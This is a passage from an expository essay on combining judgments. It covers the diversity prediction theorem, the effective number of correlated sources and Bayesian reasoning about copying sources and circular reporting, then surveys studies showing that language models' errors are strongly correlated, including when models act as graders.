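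A commenter replied that a group should average its members' probabilities and then choose the best action for whatever penalty applies. Yudkowsky accepted this as a defence of deferring to the group, but not of the argument from the equation.

*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* later proved that, for ordinary means, the equation extends beyond squared error to a family of error measures called Bregman divergences, and to no others. Forecasters often score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the event that happened. Wood and colleagues obtain a matching equation for that score if one combines the forecasts with a rescaled geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ probabilities).

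For answers that are either right or wrong, they prove that the benefit of combining always depends on which answer is correct, so it can't be determined from disagreement alone. The benefit can even be negative, as it is for majority votes on the hard questions in the previous section.

### Expected error over many questions

The diversity prediction theorem describes one question after someone has learned the answer. Predicting how well a crowd will do requires looking at errors over a run of questions. Let $B$ be the average error of the crowd's members over the run, with signs kept. Let $\mathrm{Var}$ be the average variance of their errors, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ the average covariance between two members. Covariance is positive when two sources tend to stray from their own average errors in the same direction, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. The crowd's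 expected squared error is

$$E\big[(c-\theta)^2\big] = B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Cov} .$$

Wood and colleagues credit this formula to Ueda and Nakano (1996), and Page also uses it. It follows from the definition of a mean. The expected square of the crowd's error is the square of its average, $B^2$, plus its variance. That variance is the sum of $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$, which gives the other two terms.

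Only the variance term shrinks to zero as the crowd grows. The squared bias stays the same if newcomers have the same average bias as existing members, and the covariance term rises from zero towards its full value. For example, suppose each judge's guess of an ox's weight is 10 pounds too high on average, with a standard deviation of 60 pounds and a correlation of 0.2 between any two judges' guesses.

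| Judges | Squared bias | Variance term | Covariance term | Expected squared error | Its square root, in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3,600 | 0 | 3,700 | 61 |
| 10 | 100 | 360 | 648 | 1,108 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 36 | 713 | 849 | 29 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 720 | 820 | 29 |

Averaging ten judges' guesses cuts the typical error almost in half. Adding ninety more judges cuts it by only another 4 pounds, because most of the remaining error comes from causes that the judges share.

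The formula also shows that a less accurate judge can be the better addition. Suppose an unbiased judge's errors have variance 100. Adding a second unbiased judge with the same variance and a correlation of 0.8 gives an average with variance (100 + 100 + 160)/4, or 90. Adding an unbiased judge with twice the variance but no correlation gives (100 + 200)/4, or 75. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, found that negatively correlated judges are better still, since one tends to be too high when the other is too low. But this works mainly in small groups. The variance of a mean can't be negative, so the average correlation among $n$ equally variable judges can't fall below $-1/(n-1)$, which is −1 for two judges and only −0.01 for 101.

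Bias and correlation limit a crowd's accuracy, but they don't necessarily make it less accurate than its members. By the diversity prediction theorem, a simple average beats a member picked uniformly at random. Davis-Stober and colleagues concluded that even if better members are picked more often, a weighted average is almost always preferable unless one can identify the best member with certainty.

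Diversity alone is a poor guide to correlation. In a large crowd whose members have the same bias, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, the expected diversity is about $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Uncorrelated members with variance 100 therefore have an expected diversity of about 100, the same as members with variance 200 and a correlation of 0.5. If both crowds are unbiased, the first crowd's average has almost no error, while the second's has an expected squared error of about 100.

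### The effective number of sources

The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources whose mean would vary as much as the mean of the actual, correlated ones. If every source has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, each covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the mean is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big) .$$

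The mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent sources would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} .$$

When $\rho$ is positive, this number approaches $1/\rho$ as the crowd grows. The denominator in the formula for this number is called Kish's design effect, after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Interviewing ten neighbours reveals less about a country than interviewing ten people from different towns, and the design effect measures how much less.

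| Actual sources | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

Even a small correlation matters in a large crowd. If errors like those of Galton's 787 entrants had a pairwise correlation of 0.05 across repeated shows, the entrants' mean would be only as accurate as the mean of fewer than 20 independent judges. It would typically miss by about 14 pounds, instead of the 2 pounds expected if the errors were independent.

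Statisticians have known about this loss for decades, but its size still surprised them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, tried to give an intuitive explanation of Clemen and Winkler's result that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

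The same formula applies to a majority vote among repeated answers from one language model, which share the model's learned errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, tested three families of models on school mathematics problems. With 32 answers per problem, the effective number was 96 to 98% of its ceiling, or only about two independent answers. Varying the wording of the instructions reduced the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, by 16% on average. Extra answers cannot raise the ceiling, but a 16% reduction in correlation raises it by about a fifth.

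### What the effective number leaves out

Adding 10 to every estimate changes neither the variances nor the correlations, so the effective number of sources does not reflect shared bias. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* extrapolates from a survey in which people guessed the distance between two places, and estimates that the average guess of all 8 billion people on Earth would come within 50 km of the truth. But if everyone pictured the same distorted map, even an infinite crowd might be 100 km off.

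Unequal correlations cause a different problem. For a simple mean of equally variable sources, one can put the average correlation into the formula and get the right answer. The result describes that mean, though, and not the information the sources contain. Suppose nine of ten websites copy one article and the tenth did its own research. The average correlation is 0.8 and the effective number about 1.2. Someone who spotted the copying could give the article and the independent site equal weight and get the full value of two sources. In such cases Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that one can sometimes only place bounds on how many independent experts a dependent group is worth. (Choosing the best weights is a problem of its own, and a later section returns to it.)

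The ceiling of $1/\rho$ also assumes that each new source is as correlated with the rest as the existing sources are. If sources came in identical pairs, with no correlation between pairs, the effective number would be half the actual number, however many sources there were.

Correlations between pairs of sources determine the expected squared error but not how the errors are distributed. For example, two large crowds might both consist of unbiased sources with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.05 between each pair. In one crowd, a common cause shifts every estimate by about 2 on every question, sometimes up and sometimes down. In the other, it shifts every estimate by about 22 on one question in a hundred and has no effect on the rest. Both crowds have an effective number of sources close to 20, but only the second occasionally makes a very large error.

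Majority votes are even more sensitive to this. The five equally correlated crowds compared in the previous section each have an effective number of sources of at most about nine, but their majority accuracy ranges from 40% to 100%.

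## What one more agreeing source is worth

The effective number of sources describes how a whole crowd performs over many questions. Someone weighing testimony usually has a narrower problem, which is how much more confident to be when a second source agrees with the first.

### The likelihood rule

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives an exact answer. Let $H$ mean that the claim is true and $\neg H$ that it is false, and let $X$ and $Y$ mean that the first and second sources assert it. Then

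$$\frac{P(H\mid X,Y)}{P(\neg H\mid X,Y)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)} .$$

The left side is the odds on the claim after both reports. The right side is the prior odds, meaning the odds before any report, multiplied by one fraction for each source. The last fraction is the probability that the second source agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it agrees if the claim is false. If these probabilities are equal, the second report doesn't change the odds.

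Suppose the prior odds are even and each source is right 80% of the time. A source is four times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false (0.8 against 0.2), so one report brings the odds to 4 to 1. A second, independent report multiplies them by four, to 16 to 1.

Now suppose the second source copies the first source 75% of the time and otherwise judges for itself with the usual 80% accuracy. If the claim is true, the second source agrees with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.95. If the claim is false, it agrees with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.80. The ratio is about 1.19, so the odds rise only from 4 to 1 to 4.75 to 1. Although the second source is right as often as the first, its agreement raises the probability of the claim from 80% to just 83%.

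A source that may be copying disagrees with probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.20 if it is false, so its disagreement divides the odds that the claim is true by four. Disagreement from an independent witness would have the same effect, because a source that disagrees cannot have copied. Agreement is weaker evidence because a source that agrees probably did copy.

| What the sources report | Odds that the claim is true |
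|---|---|
| One source asserts it | 4 to 1 |
| Two independent sources assert it | 16 to 1 |
| The first source and one copyist assert it | 4.75 to 1 |
| The first source and ten copyists assert it | 22 to 1 |
| The first source and nine copyists assert it, one copyist denies it | 4.7 to 1 |
| The first source and eight copyists assert it, two copyists deny it | About even |

The eleven agreeing sources are worth about 2.2 independent ones. In the bottom row, nine sources disagree with two, and the listener has no reason to favour either side.

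As in the opinion-leader model, the majority of a large crowd of such copyists is right only when the first source is right. A listener who knows the copying rate can do much better by counting dissenters. About 5% of the copyists will disagree if the first source is right and about 20% if it is wrong, so with a thousand copyists the listener can be almost certain which is the case.

### Followers who agree whatever the truth

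Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this rule to ask whether a layperson should side with the majority when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They agree with the guru with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the last fraction in the formula is 1, and the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

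Even a follower who adopts the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds nothing if that percentage is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A track record won't show that someone is a blind follower, because blind followers are exactly as reliable as the guru. For this reason Goldman objects to a 1981 model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which gives weight to the opinion of every person one respects and would therefore count each follower separately.

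A second expert's agreement adds support only if the listener has reason to think that expert might have avoided the first one's mistake. The second expert may have run a separate experiment, for example, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons. If the listener has no such reason to count each additional member of a large group, a smaller group of reliable and fairly independent experts can outweigh it. Goldman would not tell a layperson to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous.

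Goldman's result is mathematically sound, but it is harder to apply because laypeople seldom know how experts reached their opinions. Goldman allows that scientists may deserve a presumption of partial independence, because one expects them to criticise each other. John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that people should treat opinions as independent unless they have evidence otherwise.

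Unanimity can be evidence that sources are copying. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, and a listener thinks it equally likely that all the later sources judge independently and that all of them copy the first. One agreeing source raises the odds that the first is right from 4 to 1 up to 6 to 1, and a second raises them to 6.3 to 1. After that the odds fall, to 5.3 to 1 with five agreeing sources and 4.4 to 1 with ten. Ten independent sources would all agree with a correct first source only 11% of the time, so a long run of unanimous agreement mainly suggests copying.

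### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that the principle behind Goldman's examples is not true in general, and offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt explain Coady's objection in their survey of the dispute, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Goldman treats the listener's probabilities as fixed, but learning that sensible people trust an expert can change the listener's estimate of that expert. People who are bad at forecasting the weather may still be good judges of forecasters, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.

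An invented example shows how much one more agreeing source can matter. A forecaster is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a fraud, who is right half the time. If rain and no rain start out equally likely, a forecast of rain makes the odds of rain 2.3 to 1. A neighbour who knows nothing about weather has checked the forecaster's record, using a method that would lead them to trust 80% of experts and 20% of frauds. If the neighbour repeats the forecast, the odds rise to 4.6 to 1. More neighbours who each checked the record separately would raise the odds further, but never above 9 to 1, because their agreement is only evidence that the forecaster is an expert, and even experts are wrong 10% of the time.

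So Coady is right that a follower with no knowledge of the subject can provide evidence about it. But the formula still holds, because the neighbour in the example repeats 59% of true forecasts and 30% of false ones, and so does not meet Goldman's definition of a non-discriminating reflector.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a similar effect with measuring devices. If nobody knows how reliable a device is, a second positive result from it raises confidence that it isn't just producing noise. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that repeating a test on the same device can therefore be worth more than using a different one, depending on how reliable the device seems.

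In *What to Believe Now*, Coady applies the argument to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, they are well placed to judge which colleagues deserve trust, so a layperson still has reason to side with the majority. Alexandra (2014), in a review with the same title, finds this persuasive but rejects Coady's parallel claim about rumours. Coady holds that people tend to pass on only the rumours they find plausible, so a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, unless it spreads because it meets some deep psychological or social need.

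Alexandra objects that a rumour may seem plausible only because it fits other false beliefs its audience shares. In medieval Europe the blood libel, a false accusation of ritual murder against Jews, spread widely among people already hostile to them. But workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate over time, according to research Alexandra cites. Employees have a stake in the truth, some of their colleagues know the facts, and people remember who misled them. In the formula's terms, a chain of listeners adds evidence only if they are more likely to pass on a rumour when it is true, which depends on what they can check.

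Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady. According to Christensen and Lackey (2013), in *Introduction*, she argues against the common assumption that disagreement from several equally competent people counts for more than disagreement from one only if their beliefs are independent. Lackey argues that agreement from an autonomous follower of a source provides extra support even if the follower's belief rests entirely on the source's word. Such a follower considers whether the source is reliable, stays alert to contrary evidence and compares the claim with background knowledge. A follower who merely parrots the source provides no extra support. Lackey explains this without a principle about independence, on the grounds that someone who would believe anything is irrational and therefore not an equally competent judge.

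### When agreement was predictable

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett answers Lackey with a case in which nobody copies and everybody is rational. Millions of people judge a chick's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all call one bird male. One person, Dawn, uses an equally reliable method based on head movements and calls it female. An onlooker who knows all this should consider the two answers equally likely. Without Dawn's answer, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the bird is male, whether one person used the strut method or millions did.

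Even if people have never met and each thinks autonomously, their judgments may not be independent. Finnur Dellsén published a proof meant to show that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable, which the philosopher Jack Wright faults partly for treating autonomy and independence as equivalent. Wright still values autonomy because it brings in a greater variety of criticism, which makes a mistaken consensus less likely.

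Barnett proposes that one belief depends completely on another if a well-informed observer could have predicted the first with certainty from the second. This accounts for Lackey's examples too. Suppose Beth gets five out of six logic problems right, so her answer alone gives odds of 5 to 1 that it is correct. Chad copies Beth's answers but checks them first, and he catches half of her mistakes. He always agrees with a correct answer and agrees with a wrong one half the time, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1. An independent student as good as Beth would raise them to 25 to 1. If Chad never changed any of Beth's answers, his agreement would be completely predictable and the odds would stay at 5 to 1.

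Chad might instead check only whether Beth is generally reliable, and copy her answer if he decides she is. An onlooker who doesn't know what Chad decided learns something when the answers match, because the match suggests that Chad found Beth reliable. If the onlooker already knows Chad's opinion of Beth, his copied answer adds no evidence.

Another of Barnett's cases shows that predictability is not quite the right test, though. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless the die shows a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and it is right 72% of the time, but it is worthless to anyone who has seen Beth's because whether the two match depends only on the die. Barnett explains this as a mixture of two defects, a known opinion and an irrelevant die. Goldman's condition covers it directly, since Chad agrees with Beth five times in six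 whether she is right or wrong. How often a source disagrees is therefore a poor guide to its value. The copyists in the table above disagree with the first source only 8% of the time, half as often as Chad, but their disagreement is informative because it comes from looking at the question.

A very accurate source can add nothing for the same reason. If Dawn asks three independent classmates as good as Beth and adopts the majority answer, she will be right 93% of the time, more often than any one of them. But her answer adds no information for someone who has already seen their three answers.

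Barnett also describes a kind of dependence that makes agreement worth more. If two people have complementary strengths and never make the same mistake, any answer they agree on must be right. The milder version, in which they rarely make the same mistake, seems realistic to Barnett.

### Circular reporting

All these calculations assume that the listener knows who might have copied whom. Pilditch and colleagues point out that sources may agree because they share evidence, talked to each other or have similar backgrounds, and that the listener may be unable to tell which from the agreement alone. In the experiments they review, people judged the effect of shared backgrounds fairly well but overlooked how far shared evidence makes reports redundant. Even an ideal reasoner lacks a general method. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a causal diagram that cannot contain loops, and Pilditch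 and colleagues argue that such networks cannot properly represent even a small group of sources who also talk to one another.

In circular reporting, a claim returns to where it started and appears to confirm itself. Eric Randall described a case in *The New Yorker* in 2014. In July 2008, a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name Breves had made up. British newspapers later used the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 *Telegraph* piece as evidence for it.

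A journalist who takes a name from Wikipedia will print it whether or not anyone in Brazil has ever used it, so the newspaper article adds no evidence beyond the original edit. A reader who treats the encyclopedia and the newspaper as two independent sources, each right 80% of the time, will put the odds at 16 to 1 even though the only evidence is one anonymous edit. Following the footnote can strengthen this mistaken confidence, because it leads to a professional publication that appears to confirm the claim.

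Dates can show where such a loop began. Breves's edit came first, then the newspaper, then the footnote, and Randall reported that a web search found no use of the name before the edit. To see this, a reader needs the claim's provenance, the record of where it originated and who passed it on. The *Telegraph* citation pointed readers to a later copy instead.

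## How strongly the errors of AI models are correlated

A language model's answer usually doesn't show which texts it is based on, so researchers can't compare dates and footnotes to find out whether two models learned a claim from the same source. Instead, they give many models the same questions, check the answers against a key, and count how often models get the same questions wrong.

### Measuring shared error

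How often two models agree doesn't measure how correlated their errors are, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 81% of questions. Suppose two other models are each right 60% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and they pick the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. They agree on only 61% of questions, even though they share far more errors than the first pair.

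Researchers therefore look at the errors separately. They can ask how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, how strongly the two lists of right and wrong answers correlate, or how often both models fail at all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, connect the last two. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

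$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two models' errors, counting each false claim a model accepts as 1 and each one it rejects as 0, so $\sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$.

Suppose a model accepts 20% of false claims, and a second model with the same error rate checks it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. But if the less correlated checker accepts 30% of false claims, 10.8% get past both, which is more than with the original checker.

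Gorbett and colleagues saw something similar in 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the probes' error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

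### Shared wrong answers on exam questions

The largest measurement comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used two leaderboards, or public rankings of models by test score. On the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options.

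When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% of the time on Helm. If models chose at random among the wrong options, the figures would be 13% and 33%. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance, so the excess was not due to a few closely related models.

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In the regression Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, the rate is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raises the rate from about 40% to 45%.

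Better models can have more strongly correlated errors and still share fewer errors in total. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.2, are both wrong on 13% of them. Two that are each wrong on 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, are both wrong on 2.6%. A panel of better models makes fewer mistakes, but its members are less likely to catch each other's.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their similarity measure corrects for accuracy and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that both choose option B count as less alike if one was nearly certain and the other nearly undecided.

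When one model grades another and both make the same mistake, the grader marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which models scored real résumés and each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may be unsuited to the job, so the difference may not all be due to error. Firms made their best hires when they used the latest models, even though those models' scores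 were more correlated than the scores of randomly chosen ones, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of independence.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven developers judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs.

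The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, their majority was right about 94% of the time.

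All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one pair. Their unanimous verdicts, on 319 pairs, were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model dissented.

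The panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on all four datasets that Kohli tested, including one in which the models chose the better of two responses. On the other three, the best single model beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although identifying that model requires the answer key. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's worth, to 1.94 independent votes.

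Giving the models unequal weights did not help much either. On the original 1,000 pairs, weighting by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement lowered it to 70.7%, since it can overrate judges who repeat one another's mistakes. A third method, which also accounts for the correlations, reached 72.4%. It closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on the response-comparison task but lowered the panel's accuracy on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%. Simply removing Google's model raised the original panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

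Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence datasets. That corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Kohli simulated each panel of ten people by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred for each pair, so its members have nothing in common except the pair they labeled. Real people with the same schooling or dialect would share some misreadings, so the comparison probably understates how correlated people's errors are.

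The simulated people also show how much correlation comes from the questions alone. Kohli built them to be independent on each pair, but they still lose four to six of their ten votes because some pairs are hard or ambiguous for everybody.

### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Kohli tried to account for difficulty by sorting the pairs into three groups based on how much the hundred people disagreed. He then simulated independent judges with each model's actual error pattern within each group. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and independent voting, and using ten groups explained 13.5%. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes.

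This control assumes that the questions that divide people are also the ones that are hard for models. But a pair that nearly everyone finds obvious might still confuse every model, and Kohli's method would then treat a question that is difficult for models as an easy one. Defining difficulty as whatever models get wrong doesn't solve the problem, because difficulty then just means that models fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the largest pattern in its model judges' errors reflected difficulty, but it identified difficulty by the number of judges that failed on each item.

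The 51 pairs that all nine models missed seem to reflect both flawed questions and mistakes by the models. Of these pairs, 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement, and for 22 of them fewer than half of the people had chosen the supposedly right label. But in about half of the 51, the models wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs. The models seem to share a bias in how they apply that label.

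A wrong answer key can make models' errors look correlated when they are not. In a hypothetical test with four options per question, the key is wrong on 3% of questions. Two models make independent mistakes, which are spread evenly across the wrong options.

| True accuracy of each model | Measured error correlation | Same answer when the key marks both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.05 | 40% |
| 85% | 0.13 | 60% |
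| 95% | 0.35 | 89% |

Accurate models make few real errors, so a large share of their apparent errors come from questions where the answer key is wrong. On those questions, the models agree because they are both right. This makes the errors of better models appear to converge in the table, although their real errors do not.

There is evidence that questions many models get wrong are more likely to be faulty. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering. Experts then reviewed a shuffled list of the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. They wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones. Their complaints included ambiguous wording and questions with more than one defensible answer.

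Even with a perfect answer key, some wrong options usually attract more errors than others. If three-quarters of all wrong answers go to one option, two otherwise independent models will give the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both are wrong, almost the same as the Helm figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and so attract the more accurate models. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of how well models understand proverbs, is consistent with this. Wrong options that nearly matched the proverb drew more errors than unrelated ones, and the gap was larger for more capable models. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guess, their errors were spread almost evenly across all types of wrong option.

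Models can be marked wrong together because a wrong option is tempting or because the answer key is faulty, and the difference matters to someone who relies on a panel of models. A tempting option misleads all the models at once, so the panel's error is real, whereas a faulty key marks the panel wrong when it was right. No study has yet separated the two causes on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. The rise of shared error with accuracy is therefore well documented, but its size is uncertain.

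### Panels against their best member

If models often fail together, a majority vote should be less likely to beat the best model in the group. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested every group of three models on three benchmarks. The majority vote beat the group's best model in 9.95% of groups on a broad knowledge test, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

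Those rates are slightly too low, because the best member was chosen by its score on the same questions. When Donghwan Kim chose the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the majority on the other half, the rates rose to 16%, 13% and 3%. In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. But the two weaker members outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

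A majority can lose to its best member even when all errors are independent, as the example of one 90% voter joined by two 60% voters showed. A benchmark of Colombian law shows the contribution of correlation more clearly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' accuracies ranged from 58% to 90.5%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the best, and the majority was right on 84.3% of questions. Independent voters with the same accuracies would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

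When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Including questions that only one model missed would inflate this average, because each would count as full agreement. Only five questions were missed by all 15 models. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not received or on a court ruling issued after their training.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that strong models resembled other strong models more than they resembled models from the same company. They reasonably take this as a sign of shared competence, but it is weak evidence of shared error. Strong models would form such a group even if their mistakes were independent, because they usually choose the right answer.

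Errors can cancel in numerical estimates in a way that they can't in answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale because the quantities range over many powers of ten.

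Most of each model's error was the same every time it answered a given question, and this repeated part made up 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Different models also erred in the same direction. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this common tendency, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Faulty answers in the key were not the main reason, since leaving out the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

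A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of five copies of a single model, but it did not beat five copies of the best model. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, their disagreement fell by 93% but the error they shared did not change, so they moved toward consensus without getting closer to the truth. These were fairly small models that answered without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest systems.

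### Open-ended answers

Models also respond similarly when a question has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found very similar responses to open-ended requests, both among related models and across model families. They also found that models are unreliable judges of responses that people disagree about. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett reported the same year that models' responses to creative tasks are much more similar to one another than people's are.

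Poems and metaphors have no correct answer, so models that produce similar ones are not sharing an error. But someone who asks several models for a range of ideas may get much less variety than the number of models suggests. Similar open-ended responses could also be a sign that models will make the same mistakes on questions that do have correct answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) considered every possible group of five from 38 models and picked the 200 groups with the most varied open-ended responses. It compared these with equally able groups, counting how often the five models gave the same wrong answer when all of them were wrong. As the title states, variety in the open-ended responses predicts how models fail together.

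### Measurements on newer models

Many of the models in these studies are a year or more old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Among 15 of the models, the average error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Kohli found similar correlations with an older panel, so the errors of newer models are not obviously more independent.

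Chen then looked at how often all the models fail on the same question, because no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can succeed there. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model with one bell-curve factor, like the one Turkmen and colleagues used to derive their error floor, predicts 2.1% from the correlations between pairs. Allowing each pair its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. Something that comparisons of two models at a time do not capture affects all the models at once. With only 17 such problems, though, a few errors in the answer key would account for much of the excess.

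The format of a test also affects how often all the models fail on the same question. On a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, at least one model got almost every question right. When Chen asked the same questions without options, all the models failed on 12.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that, in a large pool, some model will pick the right letter by luck. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so the 12.7% may include grading errors that those five models share.

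Correlations are much higher in forecasting, but they are easy to misread. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. An error here is the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so all forecasters' errors on a question depend on the same outcome.

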